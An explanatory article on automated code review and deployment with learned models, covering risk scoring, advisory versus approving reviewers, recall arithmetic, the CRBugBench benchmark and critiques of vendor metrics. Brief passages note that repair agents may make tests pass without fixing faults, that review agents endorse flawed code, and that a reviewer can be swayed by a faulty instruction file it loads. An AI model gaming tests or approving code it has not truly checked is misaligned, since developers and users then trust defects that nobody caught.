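# Automated code review and deployment with learned models: missed defects, false confidence and how to audit the reviewer

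## Where learned models sit in code review and deployment

Code review is the examination of a proposed edit to a codebase, usually by someone other than its author, before the edit is merged into the shared version. The proposed edit is called a *change*, or a pull request on GitHub and a diff at Meta. Reviewers look for defects, keep designs consistent and spread knowledge of the code through a team. Changes also go through CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which automatically builds, tests and releases them. Learned models now take part in both code review and CI/CD. An *automated reviewer* is a system that uses a learned model to comment on, block or approve changes. A *review agent* is an automated reviewer built around a large language model that can search the repository and run tools before it reports.

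Code review is much older than the learned models now used in it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates formal review to 1976, when Fagan set out a five-step inspection with fixed roles, centred on a meeting. Later research showed that reviewers found most defects while preparing alone. Teams therefore replaced the meetings, first with patches sent to mailing lists and then, from the mid-2000s, with web tools that let reviewers comment on individual lines in their own time. Teams introduced automation to assist with review, and project owners kept the final decision.

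Teams give up some of that decision because of the volume of changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an estimate from more than 100,000 GitHub developers that autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits (saved edits) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The rest of the work piles up between the two, much of it in review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The company had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Meta, where changes per developer rose 51% in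 a year, reports the same pressure on review. Automated reviewers don't clearly ease that pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived for 56% of them and easier for 22%, and those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty than the others.

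### The path of a change

An author, who may be a person or a coding agent, edits the code on a separate branch and submits the change with a description of what it does and why. A risk model may be the first learned model to process it. The model produces a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause a failure, which the team uses to decide how much review the change gets. Meta's version mainly predicts *production incidents*, failures in the live service serious enough for engineers to record and investigate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause an incident. Flagging 10% at random would catch about 10% of them, so the score does much better than chance, but it still misses 40%. Overestimating a change's risk wastes some of a reviewer's time, while underestimating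 it can mean that a dangerous change gets only a light review.

The CI system then builds the software with the change and runs automatic tests. Many teams require a passing build before anyone starts reading the code. Large codebases can have too many tests to run on every change, so a model may select tests by predicting from past results which ones the change could break. If it leaves out the one test that would have failed, the build passes and the change moves to the next stage with a *regression*, a defect that breaks something that worked before. A full test run may expose the regression later, after other changes have been added on top of it.

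Models also fix problems found by the build or by reviewers. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent that commonly handles failed builds, review comments and conflicts with other people's edits after code is submitted. The agent does this for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The obvious risk is that a repair makes the test pass without fixing the underlying fault.

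Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct when its errors are subtle. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. 40% thought it had become more common since AI-assisted coding, while 26% thought it had become less common. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the problem at hand but caused a regression in the way nearly everyone views mail. The team realised this only after checking in the fix.

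A reviewer can approve a change, reject it or ask for revisions, which leads to another round of review. An automated reviewer adds comments. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review* runs several agents in parallel, each searching the change and the surrounding code for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. This takes 20 minutes on average, while GitHub's equivalent, Copilot, usually takes less than 30 seconds. False findings waste the author's attention, and if the tool misses a defect, the human reviewer, if there is one, is the last person who could spot it before the merge.

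Merging adds the change to the shared codebase. Many repositories require one or more approvals first, and at some companies a model can now give the approval or perform the merge. When a model approves or merges a defective change, other developers build on the defect, and only the checks during and after release remain to catch it.

Teams often release changes in stages. In a *canary release*, the team gives the change to a small share of machines or users and compares their behaviour with the rest. A learned model may compare error rates or response times between the two groups and halt the rollout when they diverge. The model can delay a sound release by raising a false alarm, or let a defect reach everyone by missing it. Some defects would escape this comparison even if a person made it. For example, an hour-long canary release will not reveal a fault in a calculation that runs only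 at the end of the month, or a wrong total that triggers no error.

The remaining remedy is the *revert*, which undoes a merged change. It restores the code, but not necessarily the data that the faulty code has already altered. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that a team undoes, is easy to count, and companies like to cite it as a measure of quality. But it undercounts *escaped defects*, which pass every check before merging and come to light later or never, because a team reverts a change only when someone has noticed a defect, traced it to that change and chosen to undo it. He et al. found that the revert rate held steady or fell slightly while machines took over much of the reviewing. They read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many defects and incidents and because a growing volume of changes dilutes the share.

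### Models that advise and models that decide

The same model can do very different amounts of damage depending on what its output triggers. An advising model produces a comment or score for a person to weigh, and the change does not move until someone acts. A defect the model misses therefore reaches the codebase only if a person misses it too. A deciding model advances or blocks the change with no further human action, so a defect it misses goes straight to the next stage. Wrongly blocking a change is easier to correct than wrongly approving one, because an author whose sound change is blocked will complain, whereas a wrong approval gives nobody a reason to look.

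Often a setting determines whether a learned reviewer only advises or can also decide whether a change is merged. Anthropic's Code Review is designed to advise. It always reports a neutral status to GitHub, so it never blocks a merge itself. But its documentation explains how a team's own CI system can read the number of important findings and block the merge if there are any. By default, Copilot leaves a comment that does not count towards the approvals a repository requires. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let it submit approvals that do count. They can restrict this option to chosen file paths, and an approval lapses when the author pushes new commits. Even with the option off, each review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which a person can act on or ignore.

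Anthropic's Claude Ship, which appeared in November 2026, assigns the roles to separate agents. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), one comments, a second repairs failing builds and answers review comments but cannot approve or merge, and a third approves changes under a written policy that the team keeps in the repository. Anthropic recommends that most customers run the approving agent in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval for merging. In this arrangement, which engineers call *shadow mode*, the system records its decisions but they have no effect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports, citing the product's documentation, that a change can be submitted and merged without further human involvement if the team has the right policy and switches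 on GitHub's automatic merging. Meta already runs a system that approves and merges low-risk changes by itself.

An automated reviewer meant only to advise can also end up making the decision, without anyone changing a setting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals surely followed a careful reading. Where they did not, only the automated reviewer had examined the code, whatever its official role. In public repositories, there may be no human approver at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of some 33,600 agent-written changes in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents alone had reviewed 59% of the remainder. Maintainers may have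 read some of these changes without recording a review, so the figures give an upper limit on the share that no human read.

### What silence from a reviewer is worth

A reviewer's *recall* is the share of real defects that it reports, and its *precision* is the share of its reports that are real defects. Precision is easier to observe because people can check every report. Anthropic, for example, attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each finding and uses the counts to tune its reviewer. A missed defect produces no finding to rate, so a team can collect months of favourable ratings without learning anything about its reviewer's recall.

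In a hypothetical example, a team receives 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious defect. Its automated reviewer flags 72% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 131 | 869 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 36 defects and misses 14. It flags 131 changes in total, so its precision is 27% and nearly three in four flags are false alarms. Of the 869 changes it passes as clean, 14 (1.6%) are defective. Since 5% of all changes are defective, a clean verdict cuts the chance of a defect by about two thirds. That reduction is useful, but the remaining risk is still well above zero.

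The chance that a change is defective after a clean verdict depends on its starting risk as well as on the reviewer. If a share *p* of changes is defective, recall is *r* and the reviewer wrongly flags a share *f* of sound changes, that chance is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. Suppose a sprawling rewrite has a 20% chance of a serious defect, and the reviewer has 72% recall and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. After a clean verdict, the chance of a defect is still 7.2%, higher than the 5% for an average unreviewed change. The 5% and 10% are round numbers chosen for illustration. The 72% is the best result in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) on bugs from open-source projects, counting a bug as caught if it appeared among the agent's top five findings. The agents did worse on large changes and on a company's private code, so the risk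 left after reviewing a sprawling rewrite may be higher than 7.2%.

A lack of findings can also mean that no review took place. According to Anthropic, when a Code Review run fails or times out, it posts no findings, does not retry and does not block the merge. The check's title reports the error, and a comment appears if a review is skipped because the monthly budget has run out, but someone who looks only at whether the change can merge will miss both. Teams can also tell the reviewer not to post findings for certain files or kinds of problem, and by default it does not look for missing tests. All of this can create *false confidence*, the belief that a change is safer than the evidence warrants because a check reported no problems.

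Growth in the number of changes can cancel the gain from a better reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the example replaced people whose recall was 50%. That rate is an assumption, but not a harsh one, since Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in commits that were later approved. At the old volume, the people miss 25 defects and the learned reviewer misses 14. If the number of changes doubles and 5% are still defective, the learned reviewer misses 28 of the 100 defective changes. Users then meet more defects than before, even though each change is safer on average. The gain disappears once volume reaches about 1.8 times its old level. At the 3.1-fold growth that He and colleagues measured, 43 defects would escape.

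Keeping people in the process can reduce the number of defects that escape. If a person with 50% recall also reads every change the machine has passed, and the two miss defects independently, then 7 of the original 50 escape, or 14 at double the volume. If the person skims because the machine found no problems, and their recall drops to 20%, 11 escape instead of 7. Independence is also doubtful, since code plausible enough to get past one reader may get past the next. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, and all 14 defects that got past the machine at the original volume still escape.

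## What review agents catch and miss: a benchmark of 1,800 known bugs

A team can measure a reviewer's recall only on changes with known defects. Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, assembled 1,800 such changes into a benchmark called CRBugBench. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. Each change contains a bug that developers later noticed and fixed. A review agent receives the change as it stood before the fix and gets credit if it reports that bug.

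### Where the bugs come from

The team chose popular, active projects in five languages, with one per application domain in each language, to include databases, games and security tools as well as web frameworks. People caught half of the public bugs during review, and the other half were found only after the merge.

To find bugs caught in review, the team collected 1.4 million discussion threads from about 305,000 merged changes. It used fixed rules to remove comments that were very short, came from bots or the change's own author, or were rejected by that author. The team then sampled up to 90 of the remaining threads per project and had a language model discard those about style, naming, tests or refactoring, along with concerns that the replies had settled. Of the 8,639 sampled threads, 865 (about one in ten) described a bug that the author went on to fix.

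For bugs found after merging, the team worked backwards from the fix. It looked for changes that were titled or labelled as fixes and closed a properly described bug report. It then applied SZZ, a tracing method named after its three inventors' initials. SZZ takes the lines that the fix deleted or modified and uses the version history to find the earlier change that last touched each one. If a fix corrects ten lines and eight came from the same earlier change, that change becomes the suspected cause. This can identify the wrong change, because the last change to a line may only have tidied it. The team had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the suspect lines caused the bug, which cut 1,168 pairs of fixes and suspected causes to 736. Removing vague or mismatched bug reports left 689.

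Tracing backwards from the lines a fix altered misses some bugs. If the bug is a missing permission check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves SZZ no earlier line to trace. Before these last checks, the team also kept at most 12 pairs per project, choosing those where one suspect change accounted for the largest share of the lines. Bugs caused by missing code or by several changes together are therefore probably scarcer in CRBugBench than in real software.

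Team members read 40 randomly chosen bugs and judged 37 of them (92.5%) to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected from the material available. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

### Running and scoring the agents

Each agent works in a copy of the repository with the change applied and also gets the change's title and description. The team deleted all later history so that the agent could not look up the fix. They also did not tell the agent that the change contained a bug. The agent writes a list of findings, most severe first. All ten models in the main comparison ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line program with its standard review instructions.

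An agent rarely describes a bug in the same words as the developer who reported it, so matching the two takes judgement. Three language models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) decide by majority vote whether each finding matches the original comment or bug report. Using different companies' models limits the effect on the results if one judge favours reviews written by a related model. The team also labelled 40 reviews by hand, and their labels agreed closely with the panel's, with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

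The main measure is recall within the agent's top five findings, so a correct finding in sixth place counts as a miss. The cut-off approximates the limited number of comments a developer will read.

### How many bugs the agents found

The table shows seven of the ten models on the public tasks. The averages give equal weight to the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average | Findings per review | Cost per review |
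|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 3.1 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

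Every model did worse on the bugs that people found after merging, and even the best model missed more than a third of them. These bugs had already got past whatever review the project had, so they are the better guide to how many escaped defects an agent could prevent. The 71.9% average depends on the even split between the two kinds of bug. A project whose human reviewers already catch most of the easier bugs should expect the agent to add less than the average suggests.

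Average recall rose by 24 percentage points in the five months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Part of that gain comes from Opus 5 writing nearly three times as many findings, which gives it more chances to name the known bug. If only the top finding counts, average recall rose just six points, from 36% to about 42%. The longer lists clearly contain real bugs, but a developer who reads one comment per change would have noticed much less progress.

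The results for different prompts fit this explanation. Asking for a more comprehensive list of findings raised recall by five to six points for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at little or no extra cost. It barely changed recall for Opus 5, which already wrote long lists. Using several agents per review raised recall by an average of 2.8 points and cost 3.7 times as much. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Two teams using the same model can therefore get very different results.

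Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. If that figure is in percentage points, as some of the paper's other percentages are, a model that finds 60% of the public bugs might find as few as 35% of the private ones. One reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs are visible in the change itself, against 46.1% of the public ones, but adjusting for that difference closes only a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that the private code also requires specialist knowledge that the models lack. The models may also do better on the public projects because their training data could have included that code and even some of the fixes, but not the private code. The two private codebases are unusually large, averaging over 100,000 source files each against about 3,000 for the public projects, so the drop may be less severe at a smaller company.

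### Which changes are hardest

Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to see what makes a bug harder to catch. This statistical model relates each feature of a task to the chance of a catch while holding the other features constant, and it expresses the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds. The last column below shows what an agent's 50% chance of catching a bug would become under each ratio.

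| Feature of the change or bug | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change is larger by one standard deviation | 0.591 | 37% |
| Change mixes more kinds of content, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.795 | 44% |
| Change is a bug fix rather than a new feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| Bug affects usability rather than correct function | 0.454 | 31% |
| Bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
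| Bug is visible in the change itself | 2.621 | 72% |

The effects multiply, so a bug fix that is also one standard deviation larger than average would bring the 50% chance down to about 24%. The result for bug fixes is the least obvious. The team guesses that the agent mainly checks whether the fix works and searches less thoroughly for anything else the change might break. The programming language made no significant difference, and neither did the size of the repository once the regression controlled for the size of the change.

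These ratios are associations, so acting on them may not bring the improvement they suggest. Yang and colleagues recommend splitting large, mixed changes into smaller ones, which should help when the parts are unrelated. But if a bug arises from how two parts interact, splitting them leaves half the evidence outside each change. That makes the bug less visible, and visibility has the largest ratio in the table.

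### Reading the right file and missing the bug

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the right file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 did better, commenting on the right file in 91.9% of runs and diagnosing the bug correctly in 75%.

One likely reason is that agents seldom run the code they review. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code 8%. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped sooner, with half of its reviews over by the 17th step, compared with the 35th for Opus 5. In a few cases, running code exposed a bug that other models missed. When reviewing a change to Git Extensions, a graphical tool for version control, Opus 5 installed the development kit and built a small test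 project, which proved that a required library was missing from the published program. For a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on a sample, and found that the code worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

The yt-dlp case also raises the question of whether agents could look up the fixes. The team had restricted internet access, but evidently not completely if an agent could download archived pages. A public project's eventual fix is also on the web, so the public tasks carry a risk that the private ones don't. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' transcripts found no cheating, so there is no evidence that web access inflated the scores.

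Agents also accepted claims that the code contradicted. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a condition did not implement the behaviour described in both the change's description and a code comment, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 cited the defective line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it. The team found only a few such cases among the 20 tasks it studied closely, so their frequency is unknown. They matter most where a coding agent writes both the code and its description, because every change then comes with a fluent account of the intended behaviour, whether or not the code matches it.

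### Bugs that a newer model loses

When Yang and colleagues compared models in pairs, they found that some upgrades improved overall recall but missed bugs that the older model had caught, with losses of up to 8.9%. Suppose that, out of every hundred bugs, a new model catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 9 that the old one caught. Anyone watching only the average would see recall rise by three points, but developers may have stopped checking for the kinds of bug that the old model reliably reported.

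Some of these losses are probably chance, since the same agent can produce different reviews of the same change. Upgrading to Opus 5 lost at most 1.2%, so large losses are not inevitable. Opus 5's advantage was greatest on new features and bug fixes and much smaller on refactoring, which reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour. A team that mostly refactors could pay more for Opus 5 and see little improvement.

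### False alarms and undiscovered bugs

Every task in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent flags a sound change. Opus 5 writes about six findings per review, and at most a few of them concern the known bug. The rest could be other real defects, reasonable suggestions or mistakes. A false-alarm rate to compare with the 72% recall has to come from other data.

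In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both how many bugs a review agent catches and how many of its comments are useful. They took bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues and their fixes, and traced each to the change that introduced it. A model then sorted every review comment into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Precision was only 3% to 5%, but any comment not about the one known bug counted as wrong. A more informative measure is the share of comments that were useful, meaning either hits or valid suggestions, which was 84% when GPT-5.2 reviewed each change in a single pass. When the researchers made the model look again for bugs it had missed, recall rose from 27% to 33%, but the useful share fell to 66%. With GPT-5 mini, the useful share fell from 74% to 48%.

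The same group's follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), did not find this trade-off between catching more bugs and adding more noise. It used three judge models instead of one, and the second look improved both recall and usefulness for all four models tested. Usefulness is also an imprecise measure. When three experienced developers labelled 60 reviews, agreement between any two of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

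The follow-up also measures how far favourable ratings can diverge from recall. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, yet the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

CRBugBench also contains only bugs that people eventually found, which is a limitation whichever judge is used. Agents' recall over all bugs would be lower than 71.9% if they tend to miss the same bugs as people and higher if they are good at spotting bugs that people overlook, but the benchmark can't be used to tell which is true.

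### Human comments or confirmed bugs as the standard

Several benchmarks score agents against the comments that human reviewers left on a change, and their results look much worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 changes from active open-source projects and counted how many of the human reviewers' points each model also raised. Given the change and a short summary, the models raised 21% to 31% of those points, though the paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 15%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar figures with a stricter method. It turned 234 human comments on 184 changes into automatic tests, gave each tool's review to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. Four review tools scored between 20.1% and 32.1%, and together they passed 41.5% of the tests.

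Much of the gap arises because people use review to ask for clearer names, better documentation and different designs as well as to report bugs. In the CRBugBench sample, only one thread in ten concerned a bug that the author fixed, so an agent that looks mainly for bugs will miss most human comments even if it finds every bug. A valid finding also gets no credit if no human reviewer raised it. When Zhang and colleagues read 92 comments from the four tools, they judged 84% useful, although the same tools had failed most of the tests.

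When reviews are scored by tests, they must also lead to the right repair. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a text field with a 200-character limit and asked for a field type without one. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested a higher one, and the revised code failed the test. That was fair, since a higher limit would only postpone the problem. But 82% of the tests inspect how the code is written without running it, so they can also fail a sound repair that takes a different form. On the tests that did run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38% and the fourth passed 31%.

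The test conditions also differ. Kumar gave the models between 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, perhaps a few pages, and no way to look anything up. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 processed between 2.4 and 3.4 million tokens per review, most of them text carried over from one step to the next. Kumar also found that adding surrounding code and test outlines lowered every model's score, and he recommends showing reviewers only the change. That advice may suit a model that must work from a fixed extract, but it does not necessarily apply to an agent that can choose what to read. More than half of the bugs in CRBugBench are not visible in the change alone.

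Low scores have other causes besides the standard. CR-Bench uses confirmed bugs, as CRBugBench does, yet the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about 33% of them. GPT-5 mini, the only model tested in both CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench, found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, with the second look, and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that were discovered after merging. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the weaker headline figure is due more to older or smaller models than to harder bugs. None of these benchmarks lists a model released after July 2026, and given how fast recall rose earlier in the year, current models may well do better.

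Confirmed bugs are the better standard for estimating escaped defects, because each one is a fault that someone had to fix. They measure little of what else review is for. In CRBugBench's regression, people had 2.7 times the agents' odds of catching maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later, while agents did better on severe bugs. If an agent replaced human reviewers, the code could become steadily harder to work with even though scores on a bug benchmark didn't drop. The two standards also overlap more than their advocates imply, since half of CRBugBench's public bugs come from human comments, which the team filtered to keep only those about real bugs that the code's author then fixed.

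### Reviews of agent instruction files

For some changes there may be no bug to confirm, and human judgement is the only standard. Many repositories now contain instructions for coding agents, in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, on which conventions to follow, which commands to run and what to leave alone. These files are ordinary prose, so no compiler or test suite can reject a bad edit, yet one wrong sentence can affect everything an agent later does in the repository.

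*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a separate study from CRBugBench, examined 2,870 changes to such files in 2,246 popular repositories. Of these changes, 71.9% received no review that raised a real point about the instructions. Often the instructions were part of a larger change, and the reviewers discussed only the code. The researchers then gave three review agents the full repository as it stood at the time of review and checked how many of 1,912 validated human concerns each agent raised. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%.

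These figures share the weaknesses of other scores based on human comments. The agents got no credit for valid points that people had not raised, and each ran only once. A third of the concerns were about something missing from the file, which reasonable reviewers could easily disagree about. But the agents also did badly where there was a right answer. The best of them raised 10 of 199 concerns about factual errors, and none raised any of the 38 about files, commands or practices that did not exist. In CRBugBench, by contrast, GPT-5.5 found 63% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. The two studies used different review tools, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A good record on code is therefore no reason to trust an agent when it finds no problems in an instruction file.

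In some of the misses, the review agent endorsed the error instead of just overlooking it. An instruction file in a repository for Microsoft's Azure cloud service referred to a directory that did not exist. A human reviewer objected, but OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. Yang, He and Zhou also point out that a review agent may load the file under review as part of its own instructions, so a faulty rule in that file can influence the review that should catch it.

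## What companies' figures on AI review measure

Benchmarks like CRBugBench measure how many known bugs a reviewer finds. Companies that use or sell automated reviewers more often quote figures from daily work, where nobody knows how many bugs the code contained. They count what is easy to record, such as comments, ratings and reverts. Any of these figures can improve while just as many defects get through review.

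### Anthropic's comments and ratings

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of its review tool, reports that the share of the company's own code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect.

The rise to 54% is in the share of changes that received substantive comments. A comment prevents a defect only if it points to a real one, the developer fixes it, and nothing later in the process would have caught it. Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened, or how it decided which comments were substantive. The comments from before and after the rise may also differ in kind. In their work on instruction files, Yang and colleagues cite older studies in which about 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, whereas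 Code Review mainly looks for bugs. The increase may therefore be worth more than it appears, but the percentages aren't enough to confirm that.

The share of changes that receive comments also depends on their size. At Anthropic, Code Review has findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per change, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. A team that starts submitting larger changes will get comments on a larger share of them even if its reviewer gets no better. Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled in the year before the announcement, which could easily have changed the mix of sizes.

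The figure of under 1% counts only findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so it leaves out bad findings they ignored. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers rated. If they rated 50 out of 1,000 and marked nine as incorrect, that would be 0.9% of all findings but 18% of those they rated. Neither percentage measures how many defects the tool missed.

The measured rejection rate of AI review comments can depend heavily on which comments are counted. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace, posted on 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers replied to 31,073 of them, or about 9%. They rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest. As a share of all comments, the rejections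 are only about 5% and the acceptances about 3%. Developers may have acted on many of the other comments without replying, and may be more likely to reply when they disagree, so the true share of unhelpful comments could be almost anywhere between 5% and well over half.

Anthropic's individual examples are better evidence that its tool prevents some defects. In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. In software from the storage company TrueNAS, the tool found an older bug that was wiping a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised. But a company will naturally choose successes as its examples, so these don't show how often the tool succeeds.

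### Cloudflare's specialised reviewers

Anthropic's tool left approval to people when it came out, but a later Anthropic system can also approve changes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a reviewer for its own engineers that approves changes it classifies as clean and blocks the merge when it finds a serious problem, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

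Cloudflare's engineers first tried giving each change to a single model with a general request to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. They then built a system around OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It uses up to seven specialised reviewers for areas such as security, performance, documentation and compliance with the company's engineering rules. Each reviewer works separately, with its own instructions, and can read files and search the codebase. A coordinating agent starts the reviewers, collects their findings, removes duplicates, judges how severe each issue is and posts one comment.

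The coordinator's judgement of severity matters as much as the specialists' ability to find defects. If a specialist finds a serious defect but the coordinator treats it as minor, the change can still go through. A test that checked only whether a specialist noticed each defect would overstate how many the system stops.

Technical failures can also weaken a review. Cloudflare's configuration includes "failback chains" for failed model calls, presumably lists of substitute models to try in turn. A substitute keeps reviews running, but if it is a weaker model, some changes get a worse review and the same approval. During setup, the job stops if the system cannot connect to GitLab, which hosts the code, but continues without a template if it cannot fetch one. Some jobs also failed on extremely large changes because the descriptions were too long to pass to the program as a command, which Cloudflare's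 engineers fixed by sending the text another way. Since large changes are also the hardest to review, a team should record failed and reduced reviews separately from clean ones.

Cloudflare reports running the system on tens of thousands of changes and says that it flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy". The number of changes measures use, and it would grow just as fast if the reviewer were poor. For a system that can approve changes, a more useful count would be how many approved changes later proved defective.

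### How 1.7 times as many issues became production bugs

Companies and commentators often argue for more AI review by pointing to defects in AI-written code. One of their most repeated figures comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which compares 320 open-source changes written with AI and 150 written by people. The AI-assisted changes averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the human ones.

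Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated tooling reviewed the 470 changes, so a tool probably counted the issues too. It was very likely CodeRabbit's own reviewer, because CodeRabbit says that it classified the issues with its own taxonomy, but neither account names the tool or mentions people confirming the issues. Using its own reviewer would create a conflict of interest, because too many false alarms would make the problem the reviewer is sold to solve look bigger.

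The severity figures suggest that many of these issues were not defects in the usual sense. Help Net Security reports 240 critical issues per 100 human-written changes and 341 per 100 AI-assisted ones. If "critical" meant a fault that could crash a program or lose data, the average human-written change would contain more than two such faults, and few open-source projects could keep working if they merged code like that. The overall count also includes formatting and naming issues, and the two groups differed most in readability.

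Even as a comparison of issues, CodeRabbit's figure has other possible explanations. CodeRabbit counted issues per change, so longer changes would have more issues simply because of their length. In Anthropic's data, the largest changes had 15 times as many findings on average as the smallest. CodeRabbit also acknowledges that it inferred authorship from traces left by AI tools and assumed that people had written everything else. Any AI-assisted changes in the human group would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. ADI Pod's *Why AI Code Has 1.7x More Bugs* (2026) adds that the comparison did not account for task difficulty or developer experience.

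Kodus's *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from another company that sells AI review, reports a similar ratio, with 1.6 times as many findings on AI-assisted changes. The ratio is therefore less likely to be a quirk of CodeRabbit's tool, but findings are still not confirmed defects. Kodus's data also shows a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that comes from which changes are compared. Across its whole platform, changes more than doubled in size and the time to merge them fell by 91%. Among 24 teams that were present at both the start and the end of the period, both measures barely moved. Most of the trend came from new customers with different habits.

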